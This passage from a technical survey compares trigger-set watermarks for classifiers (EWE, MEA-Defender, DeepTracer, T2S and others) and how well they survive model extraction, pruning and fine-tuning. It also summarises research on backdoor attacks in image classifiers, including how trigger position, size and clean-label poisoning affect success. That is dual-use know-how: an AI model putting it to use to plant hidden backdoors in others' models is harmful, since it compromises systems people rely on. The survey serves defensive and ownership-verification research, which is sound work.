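Jia and colleagues varied several settings of EWE one at a time, but they did not compare their position rule with a fixed position. For Speech Commands, they converted each recording into a spectrogram, an image of each frequency's strength over time, and put the trigger in fixed corners instead of using the rule. The watermark still survived in the copies.

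EWE can therefore work without the rule. Copies kept more of the watermark on Fashion MNIST, but the data and the network also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of position. A proper test would train EWE models with the chosen position, a fixed corner and a random position, using the same class pair and several runs of each. The rule plausibly helps entanglement get started, but its benefit has not been measured.

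### Searching for harmless positions

*Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (Guo and Potkonjak, 2019) chooses positions for nearly the opposite reason. The aim is for the trigger to affect an unmarked model's predictions as little as possible, so that the model still gives each image its true label rather than the secret one. For a set of images, the method searches for the position at which an unmarked model classifies the most trigger images correctly.

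They tried this with two kinds of trigger. One is a logo, which can only move as a whole. The other, which they call a key, is a set of coloured pixels whose values encode a message. Each pixel can go anywhere in the image.

Guo and Potkonjak considered using gradients but rejected them, because the gradient for one image hardly helps to find a pattern that has to work on all images. They use differential evolution instead, a search method that needs only the score of each candidate. It keeps a population of candidate positions and makes a new candidate from three existing ones:

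$$P = P_0 + F \times (P_1 - P_2).$$

If three candidates put the logo's top left corner at $(10, 12)$, $(20, 4)$ and $(14, 8)$, and $F$ is 0.5, the new candidate is $(10 + 0.5 \times 6,\; 12 - 0.5 \times 4) = (13, 10)$. It replaces an old candidate if the unmarked model classifies more images correctly with the logo at the new position than at the old one. Guo and Potkonjak measured this on 640 training images, so each candidate requires 640 predictions, whereas EWE scores every position from one gradient map.

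A key is harder to evolve because the search has to select which pixels of the three candidates to combine. When Guo and Potkonjak paired them at random, the pixels wandered and the unmarked model's accuracy levelled off at around 89%. Pairing the closest pixels made the search converge much faster.

In the finished keys, most pixels had moved towards the edges of the image, where they do not cover the object. The best position for the logo was not in any corner, which surprised Guo and Potkonjak. The search also set the logo's opacity to about 40%, so a background pixel of 100 under a logo pixel of 255 becomes about $0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 255 = 162$.

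On MNIST, the unmarked model's accuracy on the trigger images was as low as 83.30% with randomly placed pixels. After the search, it was 99.27%, close to the 99.46% it scored on the same images without the key. Since the secret label always differs from the true one, the false-positive rate could be at most 0.73%, and the measured rate was 0.25%.

On CIFAR-10, the false-positive rate was 1.08% for the key and 1.27% for the logo. The search reduced the rate by up to a factor of ten compared with a key that had the same pixel values in random positions. Only the positions differed, so this is good evidence that they affect false positives. The benefit also carried over to five newly trained networks of another type, which the search had not used. On average, they gave the key's secret label to 1.15% of the trigger images.

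For the logo, the search roughly halved the false-positive rate of Molloy and colleagues' original design. Halving the rate helps considerably if the owner requires many hits. Guo and Potkonjak calculate that an unmarked model would pass more than 25,000 times less often if the owner required at least 15 hits in 20 queries, mainly because halving the chance of each hit reduces the chance of 15 independent hits by a factor of $2^{15} = 32{,}768$.

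They also fine-tuned the marked CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 test images and measured how much success the watermark lost:

| Trigger | Loss of watermark success, in points |
|---|---|
| Key, original design | 73.97 |
| Key, searched positions | 0.29 |
| Logo, original design | 0.97 |
| Logo, searched position and blending | 1.01 |

The large improvement for the key probably has little to do with position, because the original design used pixels too faint to see and the new one uses strong ones. The two logos survived fine-tuning equally well, so for the logo, the search made false accusations less likely without affecting how easily fine-tuning removes the watermark. Guo and Potkonjak did not test model extraction, where a trigger at the edge could be at a disadvantage because it shares few features with the object.

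### Positions from the owner's signature

An owner who can choose the position freely could also invent evidence against someone else's model. Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) prevent this in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* by computing the position from a digital signature. The owner uses a private key to sign a text containing their identity and a time stamp. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the owner could have made it.

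The owner then feeds the signature into four hash functions, which turn any input into a large number that nobody can predict or control. One number determines the target class, and another determines a pattern of black and white pixels in a square block of $n$ by $n$ pixels. The remaining two determine the block's top left corner. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$, this corner is

$$\big(h_3(sig) \bmod (H - n),\;\; h_4(sig) \bmod (W - n)\big),$$

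where "mod" gives the remainder after division. The blocks in their image experiments are 6 by 6 pixels, so on MNIST the owner divides by $28 - 6 = 22$. If the two hashes were 1,000 and 777, the remainders would be 10 and 7, and the block would start at row 10 and column 7. Real hashes are far larger, but the calculation is the same.

The trigger's position provides only a small part of the protection against forgery, because it has $22 \times 22 = 484$ possible values, while a block of 36 black or white pixels can have $2^{36}$ patterns, or about 69 billion. An owner could sign text with different time stamps until the position suited the task, which would take about 484 attempts for one particular position. An attacker trying to reproduce the whole watermark by chance would also have to match the pattern and the target class.

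The training differs from that of an ordinary trigger. Li and colleagues use extreme pixel values, $2000$ for white and $-2000$ for black, although normal pixels are between 0 and 1. The model learns to give the true label when the block has the signed pattern and the target class when its black and white are swapped. An owner must show both behaviours to prove a claim. A competitor who later tries to add another block disrupts the model's ordinary predictions, because the model learned them under the constraint of the original pattern.

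Li and colleagues varied the block's position and pattern at random, and blocks of 6 by 6 pixels on 28-by-28 images reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Choosing the position carefully is probably unnecessary, because the block's pixel values are so extreme that the network can easily detect it anywhere in the image. But an ordinary image file cannot store these values, so the owner would need a service that accepts raw numbers without clipping them.

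### Random positions that carry a message

Gradients can also be the watermark itself. *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021) introduced GradSigns, in which the owner picks a random set of input values, such as the red value of one pixel and the blue value of another. The model learns to classify ordinary images as usual, while the gradients at these positions encode a string of bits. GradSigns uses no trigger and no secret wrong answer.

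The owner chooses one class and averages the gradient of the classification loss over some of its images. Let $G_i$ be this average at the $i$th chosen position, and let $K$ be a secret matrix with entries between $-1$ and 1. The owner reads bit $j$ from the sign of a weighted sum:

$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i K_{ji} G_i \geq 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose two positions have average gradients of 0.3 and $-0.2$, and the row of $K$ for this bit is $(0.5, 0.9)$. The sum is $0.15 - 0.18 = -0.03$, so the bit is 0. To store a 1, training could raise the first gradient to 0.4, which makes the sum $0.02$. An extra loss term adjusts the gradients for all the bits while the model learns its main task.

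A web service doesn't reveal gradients, but the owner can estimate them from soft labels. The owner sends an image, changes one of its values by a small amount $h$, sends it again and calculates

$$\frac{J(x + h e_c) - J(x)}{h},$$

where $J$ is the classification loss and $e_c$ is 1 at the chosen position and 0 everywhere else. Each image requires one query for the original and one for each position. On CIFAR-10, Aramoon and colleagues used 128 positions for a 16-bit message and 384 for a 64-bit one, with 50 images in both cases. That makes 6,450 and 19,250 queries, far more than a typical trigger set needs.

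They chose how many positions to use, not where to put them. More positions made it easier to embed all the bits but required more queries, so they used the smallest set that worked. The 384 positions are an eighth of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.2% to between 90.1% and 90.5%, depending on message length.

An unmarked model should match each bit half the time, so the owner needs 44 correct bits out of 64 to keep the risk of a false accusation below 0.3%. When Aramoon and colleagues rounded the weights of the CIFAR-10 model to 8 bits, only two of the 64 message bits changed. The test also worked when the service rounded its probabilities to one decimal place, as long as the owner used a larger $h$. With hard labels, the owner would usually get the same label for two such similar images.

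### Five positions compared

The most systematic experiments on trigger position come from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker secretly adds trigger images to someone else's training data. In *SoK: A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification*, Abad, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested a square trigger in each corner of the image and in the middle. They combined these positions with three sizes, up to three colours and four shares of trigger images in the training data, from 0.5% to 2%. They used four types of network and ran each experiment five times.

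On MNIST and CIFAR-10, trigger squares worked about equally well in all four corners. They worked less well in the middle if their sides were shorter than 8% of the image's width. With these smaller squares in the middle, most networks assigned the target class to only about 10% of the trigger images, no more than chance. When the sides were 8%, position made no noticeable difference.

On TinyImageNet the result was reversed. Squares in the middle worked well, but those in the corners mostly had success rates near zero, and the best of them, a large green square, reached only about 40%. Abad and colleagues note that the objects in TinyImageNet are often not centred, unlike those in the other two datasets. This could explain why a square in the middle does no harm there, but not why one in the corner fails. They conclude that no position is best for every dataset.

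Size had a larger effect than position in many of the tests. When 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images had a black square in the bottom right corner, lengthening the square's sides from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised a residual network's success rate from 40% to over 90%. The trigger's colour also has to contrast with its surroundings. Black squares in the corners of MNIST images were ineffective because the background there is black.

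These results probably exaggerate how much position matters to an owner. Abad and colleagues used networks pretrained on another dataset and retrained only the last layers, or sometimes a few more. Such a network can learn a trigger only if its fixed layers already respond to it. An owner who trains the whole network can adapt the early layers too, and can use more trigger images than an attacker who has to stay hidden.

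The squares in many watermarks are also larger. A 3-by-3 square on an MNIST digit is about 11% as wide as the image, and the 6-by-6 block of Li and colleagues is 21% as wide. Both exceed the size at which position stopped mattering on MNIST. But the experiments on position measured only how well a model learned the trigger, not whether an extracted copy kept it. Two positions that both give 100% success in the marked model could still give different success rates in the copy.

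### Covering the source class's features

A trigger's position in the frame may matter less than whether it hides the features that identify the source class. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors that respond to real objects in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*. The triggers were a pair of sunglasses for a face classifier and a tennis ball photographed with a cat for an animal classifier.

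The attacker adds faint noise to some images of the target class, without putting the trigger into any training image or changing any label. The noise is calculated so that training on these images pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on trigger images with the target label would. The table shows how often the trigger worked with the most effective method and the stronger noise. Each range covers five class pairs.

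| Trigger | Noise in 5% of target-class images | Noise in 10% of target-class images |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses on a face | 85.0–99.4% | 97.8–100.0% |
| Tennis ball with a cat | 5.3–13.4% | 10.3–36.3% |

Dao and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses worked better because they hide the eyes and nose, which the model needs to recognise a face. The tennis ball leaves the cat's features visible, and these outweigh the ball. This is reasonable, but they did not test it directly. The two experiments also used different networks and data, and sunglasses on a face may be a larger trigger than a ball next to a cat. Putting the same sunglasses on the forehead would be a better test.

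The weak results for small squares in the middle of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are consistent with this. Sunglasses remove much of the evidence for the true class and are easy to see. A small white square on a digit covers only part of one stroke and is hard to see against the white, so it leaves good evidence for the true class and adds only weak evidence of the trigger.

Covering these features can increase false positives. Even with no trigger images in the training data, a face classifier mistook one person in sunglasses for a particular other person 26.21% of the time. Dao and colleagues think the second person's ordinary glasses looked similar to the sunglasses. This mistake did not occur in the other four pairs, even when the training data included the target person wearing the sunglasses. An owner who covers the source class's features must therefore choose the target class carefully.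 The edge positions that Guo and Potkonjak found are safer because they leave the object visible to the unmarked model.

### Triggers that fill the image

Some triggers affect the whole image, so there is no position to choose. The noise patterns of Molloy and colleagues and the learned patterns of Mei and colleagues cover the image, and DeepTracer's mosaic replaces it. Abad and colleagues also tested two backdoor attacks of this kind. WaNet warps the whole image slightly and unevenly. SSBA uses a neural network to hide text in the image as faint noise that differs for every image.

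Liu, Wu and Zhang (2022), in *Robust and Imperceptible Black-box DNN Watermarking Based on Fourier Perturbation Analysis*, spread the trigger by changing the image's frequencies. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies to fine detail. To test one frequency, the owner adds a wave $e$ to each colour channel $c$ of the image:

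$$\tilde{c} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(c) + \lambda\,\mathcal{F}(e)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result back into an image, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Because the transform is linear, the whole expression equals $c + \lambda e$. Liu and colleagues scale each wave so that its squared values add up to 1. On a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels, the wave has a typical magnitude of $1/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.03$, so a strength of 4 changes a typical pixel by about 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

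The owner still has to decide which frequencies to change. A 32-by-32 image has 514 distinct frequencies in each colour channel, since most of the 1,024 terms of its Fourier transform come in matching pairs. Liu and colleagues add a wave of each frequency to a set of test images, measure how many errors an unmarked model makes, and plot the results as a heat map. They then use K-means to group the frequencies by how sensitive the model is to them, and choose a group for the trigger.

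Liu and colleagues favour frequencies in the lower middle of the range. Changes to the lowest frequencies survive image processing well but are easy to see. Changes to the highest are nearly invisible, but compressing or blurring the image can destroy them. Liu and colleagues also expect networks to tolerate low-frequency changes better, because networks tend to learn low frequencies before high ones.

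Liu and colleagues also give the model an extra output for the trigger images. Models without that output can't produce false positives, wherever in the spectrum the trigger is, but a thief who has the model's weights can see the extra output and delete it.

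## How well the watermarks survive removal and copying

Jia and colleagues designed EWE to survive model extraction, and in 2020 they tested it on six combinations of dataset and network. To simulate extraction, they sent each marked model its own training inputs and trained a new network of the same type on its outputs. The table shows each watermark's success rate minus the unmarked model's rate.

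| Dataset and type of network | Ordinary watermark, marked model | Ordinary watermark, copy | EWE, marked model | EWE, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.98% | 0.31% | 99.90% | 65.68% |
| Fashion MNIST, convolutional | 98.76% | 8.96% | 87.83% | 58.10% |
| Speech Commands, recurrent | 98.67% | 3.55% | 96.49% | 41.65% |
| Fashion MNIST, residual | 75.60% | 5.68% | 94.24% | 24.63% |
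| CIFAR-10, residual | 19.90% | 7.83% | 25.74% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 8.37% | 8.31% | 67.87% | 21.55% |

EWE averaged 38.39% in the copies, compared with 5.77% for an ordinary watermark. The ordinary watermark nearly disappeared from the copies even when the marked model had learned it almost perfectly, as on MNIST.

EWE's lowest success rate in a copied model, 18.74% on CIFAR-10, is due more to weak embedding than to copying. The marked model itself gave the secret label to only about a quarter of the trigger inputs, and the copy retained nearly three quarters of that rate. The residual network on Fashion MNIST, by contrast, learned the watermark well, but its copies retained only about a quarter of it. Their success rate also had a spread of 18 points, so some copies had probably lost nearly all of the watermark.

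The thief in these tests has the original training inputs but not their labels. Few real thieves would have those inputs, so the tests seem to give the thief an unrealistic advantage. They are probably hard tests for the watermark, because Mei and colleagues later found that their own watermarks often survived better when the thief used other photographs, as did Yang and colleagues.

### Pruning and retraining EWE copies

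Jia and colleagues also pruned the copies, removing the neurons that ordinary inputs activate least. Pruning enough to bring watermark success below 20% lowered the copies' accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, which fits the idea that the watermark and the main task share neurons.

Fine-pruning, in which the thief removes neurons and then trains the remaining weights further to recover the lost accuracy, was more effective. With half the neurons removed and accuracy intact, watermark success was about 20%, which is enough to support an ownership claim with roughly 100 queries. But the labels for this training came from the marked model, so they contained information about the watermark. A thief with some correctly labelled data might remove the watermark more effectively.

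In another test, the thief adapted a copied classifier of German traffic signs to American ones. Retraining only the last, fully connected layers gave 98.25% accuracy and did not affect the watermark, while retraining every layer gave 98.56% and began to weaken the watermark at higher learning rates. The two tasks have different classes, so Jia and colleagues had to replace the adapted model's output layer to check for the watermark. An owner could not do that to a model behind a web service.

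### What other groups measured

Later groups retested EWE and also tested MEA-Defender, whose trigger inputs blend two task classes. All the copies in the next table were made with the extraction method Knockoff, which selects queries from a pool of images. Yang and colleagues do not say which pool they used for this comparison.

| Watermark and dataset | Measured by | Query images | Marked model | Copy, soft labels | Copy, hard labels |
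|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE, CIFAR-10 | Mei and colleagues | Training set | 100% | 15.00% | 0.60% |
| EWE, CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues | Not specified | 19.44% | 13.02% | 4.67% |
| EWE, CIFAR-100 | Mei and colleagues | Training set | 100% | 50.76% | 3.62% |
| EWE, CIFAR-100 | Yang and colleagues | Not specified | 64.51% | 27.60% | 1.04% |
| EWE, TinyImageNet | Mei and colleagues | Training set | 100% | 43.76% | 10.37% |
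| EWE, Fashion MNIST | Yang and colleagues | Not specified | 100% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MEA-Defender, CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues | Not specified | 91.82% | 92.15% | 36.17% |
| MEA-Defender, Fashion MNIST | Yang and colleagues | Not specified | 95.01% | 91.22% | 26.35% |
| MEA-Defender, CIFAR-100 | Yang and colleagues | Not specified | 98.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The two soft-label results for EWE on CIFAR-10 are only two points apart, but they reflect different failures. In Mei and colleagues' test, the marked model had a perfect watermark, and the copy lost 85% of it. In Yang and colleagues' test, the marked model barely learned the watermark, and the copy kept two thirds of that weak watermark.

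Lv and colleagues, who developed MEA-Defender, also report a success rate of 18.74% for EWE in a copy. This figure and the accuracies beside it exactly match those of Jia and colleagues, so Lv and colleagues are probably quoting the original result. They also report a new result for copies that use a different network from the marked model's, with a success rate of 3.37% for EWE and 83.54% for MEA-Defender.

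In Lv and colleagues' own soft-label tests, MEA-Defender's success rate averaged 82.84% in copies of image, face, text and speech classifiers. The lowest of these rates was 59.20%, for a face classifier with 1,283 classes. They also tested all nine pairings of three network types as original and copy on CIFAR-10, where success rates ranged from 54.95% to 76.20%.

Mei and colleagues tried to include MEA-Defender in their comparison but gave up. The released code gave them lower success rates than most of the published ones. They also complain that the published results vary under identical conditions, citing 84.40% and 71.05% for CIFAR-10. Those conditions were not identical, because the first result is for a plain convolutional network and the second is for a residual one. But Lv and colleagues do report both 84.40% and 76.20% for copying the plain network into another of the same type, so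 some of the variation is unexplained. Yang and colleagues measured 92.15% on CIFAR-10, so another group could get the watermark to survive on that dataset.

The groups also disagree about whether the watermark survives in a copy trained on hard labels. Lv and colleagues say that their watermark does not, but they give no figure. Yang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 such a copy gave the secret label to 36.17% of the blends, compared with 2.01% for an unmarked model. In 50 queries, the copy would average about 18 hits and an unmarked model about one, which is ample evidence of copying.

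MEA-Defender failed completely on CIFAR-100, which may be partly because the copying worked poorly. The soft-label copy had an accuracy of 21.61%, less than half that of the marked model, so it had not learned the main task well either.

The extraction method can matter as much as the watermark. Mei and colleagues measured 87.40% for EWE on CIFAR-10 with DFME, which trains on artificial images. A fixed mark with ordinary training reached 84.80% with DFME but only 1.20% with Knockoff. DFME used 20 million artificial queries, and some of them may have activated the watermark by accident. Yang and colleagues measured only 0.98% for EWE with DFME, but their copy had learned very little, with an accuracy of 17.75%.

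### Rehearsing the theft

EWE and MEA-Defender make the watermark resemble the main task, which is intended to make a copy of the model include the watermark too. T2S, by Mei and colleagues, instead trains the marked model on the results of a simulated theft.

The owner first trains two models in the ordinary way, one with the watermark and one without. The unmarked model is the starting point for a simulated stolen model. Let $\theta_T$ be the weights of the marked model and $\theta_S$ the weights of the simulated stolen model.

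The owner then plays the thief for one step. The marked model answers a batch of 100 training images with soft labels, and the copy's weights move to bring its own answers closer:

$$\theta_S' = \theta_S - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{KD}(\theta_T, \theta_S)}{\partial \theta_S}.$$

Here $L_{KD}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs, and $\lambda$ is the step size. This step uses no trigger inputs, and neither would a real theft.

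Next, the owner tests the updated copy on the trigger set. The watermark loss $L_{WM}$ is the copy's cross-entropy loss for the secret labels, so it is high if the copy has not learned them. To reduce it, the owner cannot simply retrain the copy, because a real thief's copy will be out of reach. The owner has to change the marked model so that its answers to ordinary images teach the copy more of the watermark. The chain rule gives the direction:

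$$\frac{\partial L_{WM}}{\partial \theta_T} = \frac{\partial L_{WM}}{\partial \theta_S'} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta_S'}{\partial \theta_T}, \qquad \frac{\partial \theta_S'}{\partial \theta_T} = -\lambda \frac{\partial^2 L_{KD}}{\partial \theta_T\, \partial \theta_S}.$$

The copy's step already contains a gradient, and the owner differentiates it again, which makes this a second-order method. Finally, the owner updates the marked model:

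$$\theta_T \leftarrow \theta_T - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{WM}}{\partial \theta_T} + \alpha \frac{\partial L_{utility}}{\partial \theta_T}\right).$$

The utility loss $L_{utility}$ is the marked model's usual loss on ordinary images, $\mu$ is the learning rate, and $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy counts relative to the watermark. Mei and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 50 on CIFAR-10 and 15 on CIFAR-100. The owner repeats the cycle for about three passes through the data.

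A linear model with two features shows what the second-order gradient does. The first feature occurs in ordinary inputs and the second only in trigger inputs. The marked model computes $a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2$ with $a_1 = 0.2$ and $a_2 = 0.8$, so the trigger input $(1, 1)$ gives the secret output, 1. The copy's weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$, start at zero. The ordinary query $(1, 0)$ gets the answer 0.2. If the copy minimises half the squared error with $\lambda = 0.5$, $b_1$ rises to 0.1 and $b_2$ stays at zero, so the copy outputs 0.1 for the trigger input.

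If the owner raises $a_1$ slightly, the copy's output for the trigger input rises by half as much. Raising $a_2$ does not change the copy's output, because no ordinary query involves the second feature. With a watermark loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 - 1)^2$, the gradient is $-0.45$ for $a_1$ and zero for $a_2$. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves $a_1$ to 0.245, and the next copy's output is about 0.12. The method strengthens the watermark only through features that ordinary queries involve. Raising $a_1$ also changes the answer to the ordinary query, so the utility loss is necessary.

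A deep network has far more freedom than a model with two weights, and its soft labels can change without affecting the top class. But when the copy was trained on hard labels, which give only the top class, the watermark's success rate in the copy was still 97.56% on CIFAR-10, 90.40% on TinyImageNet and 68.68% on CIFAR-100. The watermark therefore did not pass to the copy only through the smaller probabilities.

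Both models need ordinary training first. When Mei and colleagues started the rehearsal from random weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stalled at 36.47% and watermark success at 23.00%. After ordinary training, a single pass of rehearsal sharply raised the copy's success rate. Each pass took about seven minutes for a residual network on one graphics card, with a batch size of 100. The second-order gradient needs a lot of memory, which could be a problem for much larger models.

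### How much the trigger still matters

The table sets watermark success in soft-label CIFAR-10 copies beside the copies' accuracy, with and without the rehearsal.

| Trigger inputs | Success without rehearsal | Success with rehearsal | Copy's accuracy without | Copy's accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from outside the task | 52.33% | 94.47% | 86.04% | 86.10% |
| Blends of two classes | 31.30% | 99.73% | 86.69% | 83.31% |
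| Learned pattern on one class | 3.73% | 99.87% | 86.97% | 86.87% |

With ordinary training, the choice of trigger inputs made a difference of almost 49 points. The rehearsal cut the difference to about 5 points and reversed the order, moving the learned pattern from worst to best. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the best and worst kinds of trigger input shrank from 31 points to less than 3.

The choice of source images therefore matters to an owner who trains in the ordinary way, and these results favour images from outside the task. With the rehearsal, the choice hardly affects survival but can still affect accuracy. Blends lowered the copy's accuracy by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, and outside images lowered it by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100. The learned pattern lowered it by at most half a point on either dataset and worked well for every $\alpha$ that Mei and colleagues tried.

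The models without rehearsal got no extra training in its place. A stricter comparison would have given them three more passes of ordinary training, though the lack of extra training is unlikely to explain the learned pattern's 96-point gain.

An older method, SSW, also simulates a theft but uses the result to adjust the trigger images, then trains the marked model on them. Comparing SSW with T2S therefore gives a rough comparison between improving the trigger and improving the training. With hard labels, the better of two SSW versions reached 72.40% on CIFAR-10 and 34.75% on CIFAR-100, about 25 and 34 points below T2S. On TinyImageNet the two methods were almost equal. Unlike T2S, which leaves the trigger images unchanged, SSW also needs unmarked models during training to keep false positives low.

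### When the thief departs from the rehearsal

In the rehearsal, the copy has the same type of network as the marked model and learns from the same training images. The main tests used the same conditions, so they could overstate how well the watermark survives when a thief uses a different type of network or different images.

The choice of query images had little effect on how much of the watermark survived copying. Copies of the CIFAR-10 model trained with images from CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet or STL-10 kept at least 99.76% of the watermark. Copies of the CIFAR-100 model kept between 94.48% and 98.52%, with the lowest figure for CIFAR-10 queries.

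The type of network mattered more. A second convolutional network kept a watermark rate of 99.96% on CIFAR-10, but two transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, kept 80.53% and 85.20%. The transformers were also less accurate copies. Both of their rates are still far above the unmarked model's 0.32%.

The largest loss came when the copy was trained on correct labels as well as the marked model's outputs. Mei and colleagues tested this as a way for the owner to compress a marked model into a smaller network. The watermark's success rate fell to 73.87% on CIFAR-10, with a spread of nearly 19 points between runs, and to 80.67% on CIFAR-100. They attribute the drop to the correct labels, which teach the main task without the watermark. The smaller network could also have contributed. A thief with plenty of labelled data might weaken the watermark in the same way, but would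 have less reason to steal a model.

### DeepTracer and its filter

Knockoff copies of DeepTracer's CIFAR-10 model gave the target label to 98.75% of the four-class mosaics when trained on soft labels and 74.70% when trained on hard labels. On Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-100, the rate was 100% with both kinds of label. JBDA, which makes its queries from a small set of training images, preserved much less of the watermark on CIFAR-100, where the rate was 37.25% with soft labels and 31.50% with hard labels.

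DeepTracer's lead over MEA-Defender comes partly from its filter, which keeps only the test images that work best on a trial copy. The MEA-Defender results are unfiltered. Without the filter, DeepTracer scored 94.61% on CIFAR-10 with soft labels, compared with 92.15% for MEA-Defender.

The next table shows how DeepTracer's success on CIFAR-10 depends on the copy's network. All the copies come from soft labels.

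| Copy's network | Success with CIFAR-10 queries | Success with other queries |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-like, same as marked model | 83.45% | 99.85% (TinyImageNet) |
| AlexNet | 71.45% | 55.20% (Fashion MNIST) |
| VGG16 | 58.50% | 75.00% (CIFAR-100) |
| ResNet18 | 51.65% | 90.90% (NICO) |
| DenseNet161 | 42.30% | 99.70% (TinyImageNet) |

When the thief used CIFAR-10 images as queries, the watermark's success fell as the copy's network became deeper and less like the original, although all five copies had similar accuracy. But the deepest network kept nearly the whole watermark when the thief used TinyImageNet images instead. Yang and colleagues conclude that the query images matter more than the copy's network.

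Their filter complicates this conclusion. In all their experiments, they chose the test images using a trial copy trained with TinyImageNet queries. The filter therefore favours mosaics that work on models copied with TinyImageNet, so a thief who uses the same dataset is the easiest case for the watermark. In the experiment with 98.75% success, the thief's copy and the owner's trial copy also used the same type of network, AlexNet.

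The trial copy's network did not need to match the thief's. With other networks for the trial copy, success was between 97.10% and 98.05%, still above the unfiltered 94.61%. Yang and colleagues did not vary the trial copy's query images. The VGG-like copies made with CIFAR-100 and NICO did as well as those made with TinyImageNet, so the filter does not depend on that exact dataset, but all three are varied collections of colour photographs. An owner who expects a thief to use the task's own images could make the trial copy with those. This would also show whether the drop to 83.45% comes from the filter or from the watermark.

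Watermark success also rose with the number of queries. It was 31.45% after 200,000 queries and exceeded 90% only with a million or more. Mei and colleagues used 50,000 queries for Knockoff, so success rates from the two papers are not directly comparable.

### Changing the weights of a copy

A thief can also try to remove the watermark after copying the model. Lv and colleagues fine-tuned MEA-Defender copies on the images and labels already collected for the theft, and the watermark success rate settled at 83.8% on CIFAR-10 and 81.3% on Fashion MNIST. As with EWE, the labels came from the marked model, so fine-tuning on them was unlikely to erase the watermark. Pruning 80% of the weights left the success rate at 78.6% and 70.1%, but reduced accuracy to about 64% on both datasets.

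In both DeepTracer and T2S, pruning harmed the model's main task before it removed the watermark. Pruning a DeepTracer model removed the watermark only at rates of 90% or more, when the model was useless for its main task. T2S copies kept more than 90% of the watermark until pruning exceeded 70% of the weights, but their accuracy dropped sharply after 50%. Mei and colleagues infer that pruning tends not to remove the weights used to recognise the watermark. Recognising one kind of trigger is also easier than telling ten or a hundred classes apart, so a pruned network may keep that ability for longer.

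Fine-tuning affects DeepTracer more than pruning does. The lowest result for a marked model was 56.70% on CIFAR-100, after Yang and colleagues reset the last layer and retrained the whole network. Retraining only the last layer did less damage, as it did with EWE.

Some training methods are meant to protect the watermark directly from weight changes. Wen and colleagues use random masking, which switches off weights during training. Exponential weighting makes the model depend mainly on its largest weights, which pruning usually leaves in place. But Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) compared 11 watermarks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* and found that exponential weighting offers little protection against fine-tuning.

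The thief had half of the test set, plus images from another dataset, labeled by the watermarked model. The table shows watermark success after fine-tuning for six of the schemes. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Watermark | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mark | 57.02% | 0.36% | 24.54% | 0.00% | 13.20% |
| Noise pattern | 5.93% | 84.46% | 99.14% | 0.40% | 93.80% |
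| Unrelated images, one label | 99.34% | 100% | 99.10% | 99.40% | 92.80% |
| Abstract images | 51.00% | 51.00% | 60.00% | 100% | 26.00% |
| Exponential weighting | 6.00% | 0.00% | 1.00% | 5.00% | 1.00% |
| EWE | 99.81% | 27.34% | 4.57% | 2.68% | 40.89% |

Unrelated images with a single label were the only kind that survived on every dataset, probably because they have so little in common with the fine-tuning data that training on it hardly changes how the model treats them. Unrelated images also did best of the three kinds that Mei and colleagues copied without the rehearsal, so they look like the safest choice for an owner who uses ordinary training. That advantage depends on secrecy, since success on CIFAR-10 fell to 17.26% when the thief knew the watermarking method and trained on imitations of the trigger images.

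On CIFAR-10, EWE fell only about 11 points, from 15.54% in the marked model before any attack to 4.57%. Lee and colleagues considered even the starting figure too low for an ownership claim.

### The 2021 evaluations and later tests

Lee and colleagues also tested extraction, pruning and other attacks. Each of the 11 schemes failed against at least two attacks that required no knowledge of the watermarking method, and all of them failed against a thief who knew the method. Plain fine-tuning defeated 19 of the 55 marked models if the owner needs a success rate of 10%, and 36 if the owner needs 80%. These counts include only attacks that lowered the model's accuracy by no more than 5 points.

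Lukas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a broader set of attacks. They surveyed 29 methods for changing or copying a model and tested 11 watermarking schemes, including EWE, DeepSigns and the 2018 designs, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In each test, the owner and the thief could both choose their best settings. This is stricter than the usual test, in which the watermark's inventors also choose the attacks.

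No scheme withstood every attack. No single attack removed every watermark, but combinations of attacks removed them all while leaving the copies accurate. Lukas and colleagues describe EWE as using the two classes with the most similar hidden activations, but this choice did not prevent its removal. However, they assumed a thief with unlimited computing time and correct labels for up to a third of the data.

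MEA-Defender, DeepTracer and T2S all appeared after these evaluations. Their inventors have tested some combined attacks, mainly extraction followed by pruning, fine-tuning or a second extraction. DeepTracer kept at least 89.30% after two successive extractions, and T2S lost less than one point. These tests do not include the kind of search over many attacks and settings that defeated the older schemes.

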